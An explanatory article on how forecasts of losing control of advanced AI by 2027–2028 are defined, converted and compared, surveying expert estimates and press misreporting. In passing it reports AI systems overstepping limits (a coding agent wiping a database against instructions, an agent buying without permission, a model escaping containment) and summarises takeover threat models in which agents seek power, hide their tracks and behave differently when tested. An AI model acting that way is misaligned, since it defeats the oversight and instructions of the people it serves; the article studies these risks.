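# How probabilities of losing control of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028 are made and judged

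## What a probability of losing control by a given date claims

Loss of control is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early days of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. People began attaching probabilities and dates to it much more recently. Some researchers now give a substantial chance that humans lose control within one to three years. Others give figures hundreds of times lower, and some refuse to give one.

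Many of the probabilities people quote are estimates of different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, includes figures of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. People call this quantity p(doom), but some mean human extinction by it, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. As quoted, none of the three figures has a deadline. A probability of losing control is a definite claim only if the speaker specifies the event, the deadline and the condition under which it holds.

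### A degree of belief

Anyone who doubts that a roulette ball lands on red about 49% of the time can count spins. Nobody can count losses of control, because there has never been one. A probability for it is a degree of belief, a record of how strongly a person expects the event. To pin the number down, the person can compare the event with a draw from an urn of 100 balls. A forecaster who gives 10% finds losing control by the deadline as likely as drawing one of ten red balls, and less likely than drawing one of eleven. (The comparison works better here than the usual one with bets, since the winner might have no use for the money.)

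Such a probability is a degree of belief, which has to obey the rules of probability and should change when evidence comes in. But two careful people can read the same evidence and reach very different numbers, and no measurement available before the deadline will show which of them judged better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, gave a figure of 10% to 20% and told CNN that people who offer such numbers are reporting a gut feeling. If a year passes without a loss of control, that does not refute a 10% forecast for that year, because the forecaster thought this outcome nine times as likely as a loss of control.

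### What counts as losing control

Casper and Mindermann define loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", nearly the same wording as in the first *Singapore Consensus* (2025). This definition covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The 2026 edition of the *Consensus* adds slow changes in which AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and its section on loss of control sets aside the passive cases. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events should therefore give different probabilities if one follows that section and the other counts every route to losing control.

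The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models uses a far looser definition, which covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that on a literal reading this has already happened. A coding agent wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. On that reading, the probability of loss of control by 2028 is 100%. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant the definition so broadly.

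Their own proposal distinguishes three degrees. *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. *Bounded Loss of Control* covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict Loss of Control* is permanent and as severe as possible, the main case being human extinction. To find the boundaries, the Apollo researchers reviewed 130 works, picked out 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They set the lower limit of Bounded Loss of Control at $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US homeland-security assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was small enough to be a Deviation.

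The scheme is meant to place events by both severity and persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both. Their 12 scenarios therefore give forecasters no guidance on an AI system that nobody can shut down but that does little damage, although such a system fully meets the Singapore definition. Forecasters also have to state whether they count bounded events that end with people back in control. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, people take the machines offline, and recovery is slow. *AI takeover* is a narrower term for loss of control in which AI systems themselves gain decisive power over human institutions.

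### Six endpoints

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that people who discuss when AI will transform the world often have different events in mind, and lists several, from a new capability to the death of everyone. Six events matter most for interpreting forecasts of lost control. Suppose that one forecaster, with a single consistent view of the world, gives the probabilities below, which are invented.

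| Event by 31 December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Contained incident: an AI system acts against instructions and does serious damage, and people stop it | 85% |
| AI research without humans: AI does the work of improving AI, with people effectively out of the loop | 35% |
| Point of no return: human decisions can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices | 10% |
| Visible takeover: AI systems are plainly in charge | 6% |
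| Mass death: AI causes the death of most people | 3% |
| Extinction: AI causes the death of everyone | 1% |

A contained incident requires only a failure and a successful response to it. Most of the 35% involves no loss of control, because AI research could run without people while governments and companies keep the power to halt it. The gap between 10% and 6% is partly a matter of timing, because in some of the futures this forecaster imagines, the point of no return passes in autumn 2028 but the takeover becomes visible only in 2029. A takeover may not kill most people, and an event that does may leave survivors. A newspaper could accurately report this person's "risk from AI by 2028" as 85% or 1%, depending on which event it counted.

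Real forecasts show the same spread. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces figures that Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, gave in 2023. He put AI takeover at 22%, including 7 points for a later takeover by smarter AI that the first AI builds. He put the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes such as war. He gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within those ten years. These are one person's answers at one time, and the ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives, not on a particular calendar date.

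### Deadlines

"By 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. On 1 December 2026, the first reading leaves one month and the second leaves thirteen. "Within a year" covers a year from when the forecast is made, so its end date moves. Said in November 2026, it runs to November 2027 and leaves out the last weeks of that year. Christiano's recent warning of a possible takeover within six to twelve months, which Mowshowitz reports, also runs from when it was made. A forecaster who repeats "10% within a year" twelve months later is making a new claim about a different year. Mowshowitz avoids both problems by writing that humanity could pass the point of no return "during 2027", which he thinks is unlikely but realistic.

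Even a forecast with an exact deadline can be hard to judge if control is lost gradually. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem, because people may find it hard to tell when it happened. A forecast about the point of no return can come true before its deadline without anyone knowing until much later. A visible takeover is easier to date, but it is a different and usually less probable event.

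### Conditional probability

Many forecasts carry an "if", most often that nobody slows AI development. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

In 2023, for example, Christiano put the probability of a takeover at 22% and the probability of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI at 11%. The chance of those deaths given a takeover is therefore 11/22, or one half.

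Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires the probability that the condition holds and a second forecast for the case where it doesn't. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of losing control if nobody slows development and 5% if somebody does, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Their unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. They may therefore agree with someone who gives an unconditional 17.5%, even though a reader who saw only the 30% would think they disagreed.

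The same rule lets a forecaster build an estimate in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three requirements for loss of control: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. With invented values of 40% for the capabilities by some date, 50% for the propensity given the capabilities, and 30% for the opportunity given both, the product is 6%. Each factor after the first has to assume that the earlier ones hold, so it would be a mistake to base the propensity on present-day systems if more capable ones are likely to behave differently. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low. Two people can also agree on the product but disagree sharply about the factors. If one reaches 8% from an 80% chance of the capability and a 10% chance of losing control given it, and the other from 10% and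 80%, they would want very different policies.

### Bayes' rule

New evidence should change a degree of belief by a definite amount. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so that 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if control will be lost, divided by its probability if control will hold. A precursor event is a smaller, checkable event that people expect before loss of control or that is more likely if the risk is high. Suppose one has a 60% chance of occurring this year if control will be lost by the deadline and a 20% chance otherwise. The ratio is 3. If the event occurs, a forecast of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, rises to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. If the year passes without it, the ratio is 40%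 over 80%, or one half, and the 10% forecast falls to about 5%. A forecaster who would raise the probability if the event occurred must therefore lower it if the event does not occur.

A forecaster who starts at 1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 3 ends at about 3%. The two forecasters' odds remain eleven times apart, because evidence whose weight they agree on multiplies both odds by the same factor. Getting from 1% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, or two separate pieces of evidence with ratios of about 3.3 each, provided the second doesn't repeat the first.

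### Yearly risk and cumulative risk

Comparing a three-year forecast with a ten-year one requires a common unit. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. At a constant rate the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and so the cumulative risk is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, and in reverse *h* = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/*n*).

A forecast of 50% over three years corresponds to about 21% a year. Dividing 50 by 3 gives 16.7%, which is too low, because three years at that rate give a total risk of only 42%. Division is more accurate for small risks. For example, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year by either method. The formula also gives the risk under each reading of "by 2027". At 10% a year, the risk is about 0.9% over one month and about 10.8% over thirteen months.

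A constant yearly rate is a convenient unit, but it often describes the risk poorly. If AI systems can take control only once they have a certain capability, the risk is close to zero until that capability exists and may then jump. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the capability exists from the start of 2027, a 20% chance that it first appears at the start of 2028, a 30% chance that it first appears at the start of 2029, and a 40% chance that it comes later or never, and that the risk is 20% a year once it exists. The total risk by the end of 2029 is about 18%. A constant rate of 6.4% a year would produce the same total, but would put more of the risk in 2027 and less in 2029.

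| Year | Capability exists and control still holds at the start | Chance of losing control that year | Same total at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 2028 | 28% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 2029 | 52% | 10.5% | 5.6% |

Someone who converts the three-year figure at a constant rate overstates the risk in 2027 threefold and understates it in 2029 by almost half. Extrapolating from the history of AI so far is misleading for the same reason. Years without a loss of control are weak evidence about the hazard afterwards if AI lacked the capability in all of them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that it did. The evidence in that report predates December 2025. Casper and Mindermann repeated the judgement in July 2026, but they cite the International AI Safety Report for it.

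### What official and scientific reviews report

No official review has found agreement among experts on how likely loss of control is. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 acknowledged this disagreement by quoting that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The report's latest full edition, from February 2026, again finds that opinion "varies greatly", but gives no time span.

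The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Its executive summary gives no probability of losing control. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July and expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. These reviews are less independent than their number suggests, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

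A lack of consensus is not an estimate of 50%, nor is it evidence that the risk is small. The phrase "varies greatly" does not show how many experts hold each view or how well each has judged such matters before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will be inclined to behave, and how people will deploy them. A step-by-step estimate would multiply these same three factors. The report lists the lack of detailed threat models and uncertainty estimates for the first two among its main gaps in evidence.

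## The case for about a one in ten chance within a year

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, whose 2023 estimates appear above, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026). Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, but spoke to Patel as a private citizen.

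### From automated research to a takeover

Christiano had set out most of his reasoning two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). His argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of this research within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate is several months to several years. Once AI does the research, every improvement in training or algorithms also gives the developer more and better researchers, who can find the next improvement. This feedback loop could still stall if good ideas became harder to find or if computing power for experiments ran short. Christiano thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles, though he calls the evidence very uncertain.

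The result would be an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next. He writes that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this much progress would produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every task.

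He expects such AI to escape control because developers train it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An agent trained this way may come to pursue goals that merely coincided with reward during training, and may seek power or hide its tracks to achieve them. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless developers get much better at alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

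Christiano doubts that developers would notice warning signs in time to slow down. He said in one of three Toronto lectures, covered for Newsweek by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that AI systems can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A system resisting control could also recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the AI, the government or a company was to blame.

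Weak security makes the problem worse, because if a company built a very powerful system and held it back, somebody might steal it, or the methods for building it, and continue the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, perhaps a year. He concedes that few people share this view.

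For a forecast that ends in November 2027, the date of full automation matters most. If superintelligence takes about six months of fully automated research, the automation has to be complete by about May 2027. OpenAI's 18 months run past that, to early 2028. Someone who accepts every later step of the argument but expects full automation a year later could put the risk within a year far below 10% and still see the danger coming in 2028 or 2029. Christiano's reasons for expecting full automation soon include the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and a finding by the evaluation group METR on the pace of AI progress.

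### What the one-year figures imply

Christiano gave Patel two further estimates. If developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that significantly slow them, the one-year risk is "significantly more than" 10%. And on the current trajectory, if nobody slows down, there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, the headline figure and the one third together give

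P(takeover given superintelligence) ≈ 10% / 33% ≈ 30%

On this reading, Christiano gives people about a 70% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence at least until the end of the year. That seems at odds with his expectation that people will permanently lose control unless alignment gets much better.

Much of the oddity may come from dividing two figures that rest on different assumptions. The one third applies if nobody slows down, while the 10% includes the chance that somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious slowdown has a 50% chance of happening and would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year from one third to one tenth. The overall chance of superintelligence is then about 22%, and 10% divided by 22% is about 46%. As long as a slowdown makes superintelligence less likely, dividing 10% by one third gives too low an answer.

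Timing also lowers the 30% figure. A superintelligence that appeared in October 2027 might not take over until 2028, and the 10% would not include that takeover. But if AI short of superintelligence could take over, part of the 10% should be left out of the division, and 30% is too high.

The 10% is vague. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" means only that the risk is closer to 10% than to 1%. Measured by ratios, the halfway point is about 3.2%, so someone who believed the risk was 4% could have said the same thing. In September, Christiano put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. With 4% in place of 10%, the division gives 12%. He had probably become more worried by November, since he told Patel that the possibility of very powerful AI very soon had been on his mind especially in the last few weeks, but it is unclear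 from this how far his estimate moved. He had also warned in September that his numbers were subjective beliefs and that he had no model producing precise or stable estimates.

The September figures do have the advantage of giving a rough forecast for the end of 2028. A 4% risk in the first year leaves 11 percentage points for the next two, or about 5.9% a year if the rate is the same in both. The total by 31 December 2028 is then about 11%.

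### The coin flip in Toronto

A figure of nearly 50% over three years comes from the lectures Christiano gave a week before the interview appeared. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but his definition does not require any deaths.

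EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the figure on the condition that AI labs "fail to take proactive steps". Quotations from the lecture support the number but not this wording. Wells's account and *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) both report Christiano saying that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as they could. A company that neglected safety but moved slowly, because it lacked chips or a regulator restricted it, would meet EconoTimes' condition but not Christiano's.

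Christiano also said, according to Dellinger, that companies like OpenAI are not going to build as fast as they can. His 50% estimate therefore describes a case he does not expect. For realistic policy responses, Wells and Dellinger quote him as saying only that the risk "remains exceptionally high". His three-year estimates of 15% in September and 50% in November are not directly comparable, because the first took all possibilities into account and the second assumes the fastest development.

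The coin flip allows a fairer version of the division. Christiano told Patel that his first-year risk at full speed is significantly above 10%. It is probably below the 21% that a constant rate would give, because he said that much of the risk lies further out. The one third also assumes no slowdown. Dividing the first-year risk by it puts the chance of a takeover within the year, given superintelligence, between 30% and a little over 60%. This estimate is crude, but it fits his gloomy remarks about alignment better than a flat 30% does.

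### How the press reported the estimate

Constantin quotes Christiano's comparison exactly, but the article's headline puts the risk "next year at about 10%". EconoTimes went further, stating in the summary beneath its headline that Christiano had "assigned a 10% chance". A reader of either line would think he had chosen 10% over 7% or 15%, when he had chosen it over 1%. Constantin's "next year" could also mean the calendar year 2027, whereas Christiano's year runs from November to November.

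A forecast's conditions are also easily lost. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the estimate in full but summarises it as a risk of more than 10% if developers do not significantly slow down. The summary omits the overall estimate and changes "significantly more than" to "more than", which makes the risk at full speed sound lower than Christiano said. Comparing this summary with the September figure of 4% would mean comparing a conditional forecast with an unconditional one.

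The worst distortion was a misattribution in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, which credits Christiano with saying there is a 20% chance that within a year people will be unable to live normally because they are "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said this, as Dellinger had reported four days earlier. Wilkins's opening sentence also moves the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so" and omits its condition, which appears only in a quotation further down.

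Christiano's most quoted sentence, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, can also be misread as a claim that AI will probably kill them, as in the subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us". A person's most likely cause of death can have a probability well under 50%, provided that every other cause is less likely.

### Figures from other researchers

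Readers may see Christiano's forecast next to those of several other people who work on AI safety or write about it, but few of those forecasts are about the same event or the same years.

| Person | Event | Probability | Deadline | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Misaligned AI stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | About 20% | Autumn 2027 | None |
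| Eli Lifland | Humanity no longer controls its future | None given ("very worried") | 3 to 12 months from autumn 2026 | None |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | AI capable of overthrowing governments arrives | None given ("might") | November 2027 | Trends continue and nobody slows down |
| Evan Hubinger | AI causes human extinction | More than 10% | September 2036 | None |
| Alex Turner | AI kills humanity | One in three | Ten years | None |
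| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | None | None |

Only Shlegeris gives a probability for a period that ends by 2028. His 20% does not contradict Christiano's rough 10%, because he counts a wider range of outcomes, including a war or a released bioweapon that followed from misaligned AI, even if people then regained control. However, he would not count a takeover that left daily life undisturbed. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote after reading new research on how much AI is speeding up its own development. Dellinger quotes Shlegeris and Lifland from their posts on X.

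Mowshowitz says we might see AI able to overthrow governments within a year and adds, in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "We also might not." This is about what AI could do, so even if he gave it a probability, that would not be the probability of a takeover. It fits his view that passing the point of no return during 2027 is unlikely but realistic.

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) links his figure to a post on X from September. The figure is for extinction, so his probability of a takeover over the same decade could be much higher. His statement doesn't suggest that he spreads the risk evenly over the decade, and he could put most of it before 2029 or almost none.

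The same goes for Turner, another AI safety researcher, whose one in three would come to about 4% a year at a constant rate. His figure is also the least reliable in the table, because it comes from a headline in EconoTimes, which misreported Christiano's condition. EconoTimes also gives 13 November as the last day of the Toronto lectures, whereas the organisers' page, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, gives 11 November.

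Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives his 50% estimate in his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). The estimate has no deadline, so it is compatible with almost any view about 2028. In June 2026, however, Irving told the podcast host Tom Reed that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which means between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If so, most of his 50% probably falls after 2028. He may well be less pessimistic than Christiano about 2027, even if his 50% looks more pessimistic.

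### Motive and self-selection

Dellinger points out that some of the people giving these warnings work for nonprofits that need donations, and that urgency helps raise money, but allows that it would be too cynical to consider nothing else. The point applies to Christiano, who runs such a nonprofit, but not to Hubinger, who works for a company. Critics could answer that talk of dangerous power advertises AI companies, but Christiano's call for companies to stop improving their algorithms is hard to explain as advertising for OpenAI.

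A motive to sound the alarm makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher who needs to raise funds has a 90% chance of sounding the alarm if the risk is high and a 60% chance if it is low, while a researcher with no such interest has a 60% chance and a 12% chance. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 5. A reader who started at 1% should move to about 1.5% after hearing the first researcher, or to nearly 5% after hearing the second. Neither ratio affects whether the feedback loop in AI research is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and readers can investigate that question without trusting anyone's motives.

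Wilkins also objects that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines what he says, since someone who believed it would be trying to shut the systems down. Christiano says that frontier developers have a lot of power to reduce the risk on their own, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risk, and that he joined to help OpenAI do so. This plan is open to dispute, and Dellinger thinks it fair to expect more from him than warnings and promises of better oversight. But someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely, and that a board member can make it less likely, has a reason to take the seat.

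Self-selection is the more serious problem. People who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so the fears of many AI safety researchers are weak evidence that the risk is high. The usual reply is to look at people who have changed their minds. Christiano was a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A warning from someone who expected a gradual takeoff is stronger evidence than one from someone who has predicted imminent disaster for twenty years.

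This reply is only partly right. Christiano already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so he was never among those who thought the danger remote. His view of when it would happen has changed most. Selection also affects which changes of mind the public hears about, because the press doesn't report it when a researcher quietly lowers an estimate from 10% to 4%. His shift is still better evidence than the number of worried people in the field, but it is mainly evidence about how soon AI could become capable of taking control.

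## The case for a much lower chance

Someone can accept that AI is improving quickly and still put the chance of losing control by 2028 at 1% or less. People who hold this view argue that there is no precedent, that a takeover would require many steps, that institutions and physical work move slowly, and that early failures would probably provoke a response. The best-documented low figures come from a panel reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

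### The 2026 expert panel

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year survey that returns to the same people in regular waves, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains. The members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with a sample of the public and a group of superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Members answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert, with half the experts above and half below, gave these answers:

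| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high under rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high.

Each column assumes a different pace of progress, so an overall forecast has to weight the two. In the panel's first waves, experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. If the slow figure applied to everything else, the total risk by 2030 would be 0.23 × 1% + 0.77 × 0.08%, or about 0.3%. The true total should be somewhat higher, because the remaining 77% includes progress between the two extremes. The estimate is also approximate, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. If the risk built up at a constant rate, 0.3% by the end of 2030 would mean less than 0.2%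 by the end of 2028.

The panel's figures are so low partly because it expects very capable AI to arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in Wave 8 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this agreement would come by 2039 if it came at all, or about 20% overall. Anyone who expects such AI that late will see little risk before 2029, however dangerous they think it would be.

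But late arrival cannot explain the 1% under rapid progress, because that scenario assumes AI reaches the level of the best humans. The short period might explain part of the low figure, since AI might not reach that level until 2030, leaving only months for a catastrophe to follow, and the median rises to 5% by 2050. The rest of the explanation must be a belief that even AI this capable would probably not kill hundreds of millions of people.

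Wave 9 closed before news broke in July that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions. It also closed before the autumn results that Christiano gives as reasons to expect full automation of AI research soon. Wave 10 ran from 16 June to 7 July, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits and has no new forecast of catastrophe. The newer evidence could well persuade experts that rapid progress is more likely than they thought. But by their conditional forecasts, even certainty about rapid progress would raise the median only to 1%, and for it to go higher they would also have to decide that such AI is more dangerous than they thought.

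### From mass death to loss of control

None of these figures is a direct estimate of loss of control. AI could take over and leave most people alive, or people could use AI to kill on a huge scale without ever losing control of it. A conversion requires two further judgements:

P(loss of control) = P(loss of control and mass death) / P(mass death given loss of control)

Suppose half of the panel's 1% under rapid progress comes from loss of control and the rest from war, terrorism and accidents. If half of all losses of control killed a tenth of humanity by the deadline, the chance of losing control would be 0.5% / 50%, or 1%. If only one in ten did, it would be 5%. An expert could give the panel's 1% and still be quite worried about losing control. To match Christiano's 15% within three years, though, only about one loss of control in thirty could be that deadly. Christiano thinks it reasonably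 likely that many people would die in a takeover, so the difference between the events being forecast probably does not explain all of his disagreement with the median expert.

The threshold for a catastrophe matters just as much when comparing surveys. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of the group. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, even if nobody died, though Axios summarises the findings as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an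 event, if it happened, would come by 2031. That comes to about 16% by 2031, so the two groups of experts may be much closer than they appear when "one in five" is compared with "0.08%".

### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about the same kind of event four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says 169 people took part in the four-stage contest from June to October 2022, making forecasts, discussing them in teams and revising them. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. For distant dates, they judged accuracy partly by how well people predicted one another's answers. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35%. For 2100, the figures were 2.13% and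 12%.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only 30 AI experts answered the question. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than experts have, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all subjects.

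The participants' reasons have held up better than their forecasts. Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing most of humanity would be very difficult logistically, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to pursue them, and that people would defend themselves. The first two are good reasons to doubt extinction but much weaker reasons to doubt a takeover, because an AI system, like a government, could rule a country without reaching every village. Only the argument that people would defend themselves applies fully to both outcomes.

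### Why sceptics and worried experts did not converge

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project to find out whether the two sides disagreed because they had never listened to each other. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

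The sceptics and the worried participants barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic's probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive in a growing economy would not count.

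The institute found moderate evidence against the participants having misunderstood each other or not tried hard enough, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Short-term expectations also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that settling one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities were also weak cruxes.

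The groups differed far more about the long run. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics were confident mainly that severe harm of some kind to humanity from AI would take a long time. They gave it a 30% chance over the next thousand years, fairly close to the worried group's 40%.

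These differences came from two general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after humans arrived, as many large mammals did on most continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Because the organisers chose participants who disagreed, the project cannot show how common either view is, but it does identify the assumptions a low forecast depends on.

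### The lack of a precedent

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies a starting frequency. No technology has ever taken control from humanity, so a forecaster needs a strong reason to depart from that record. A commenter on the institute's summary of the collaboration argued similarly that no supply chain has ever been automated enough for a machine, however clever, to run it without people. An AI system that killed its human workers would soon run out of electricity and spare parts, although one that kept them working might not.

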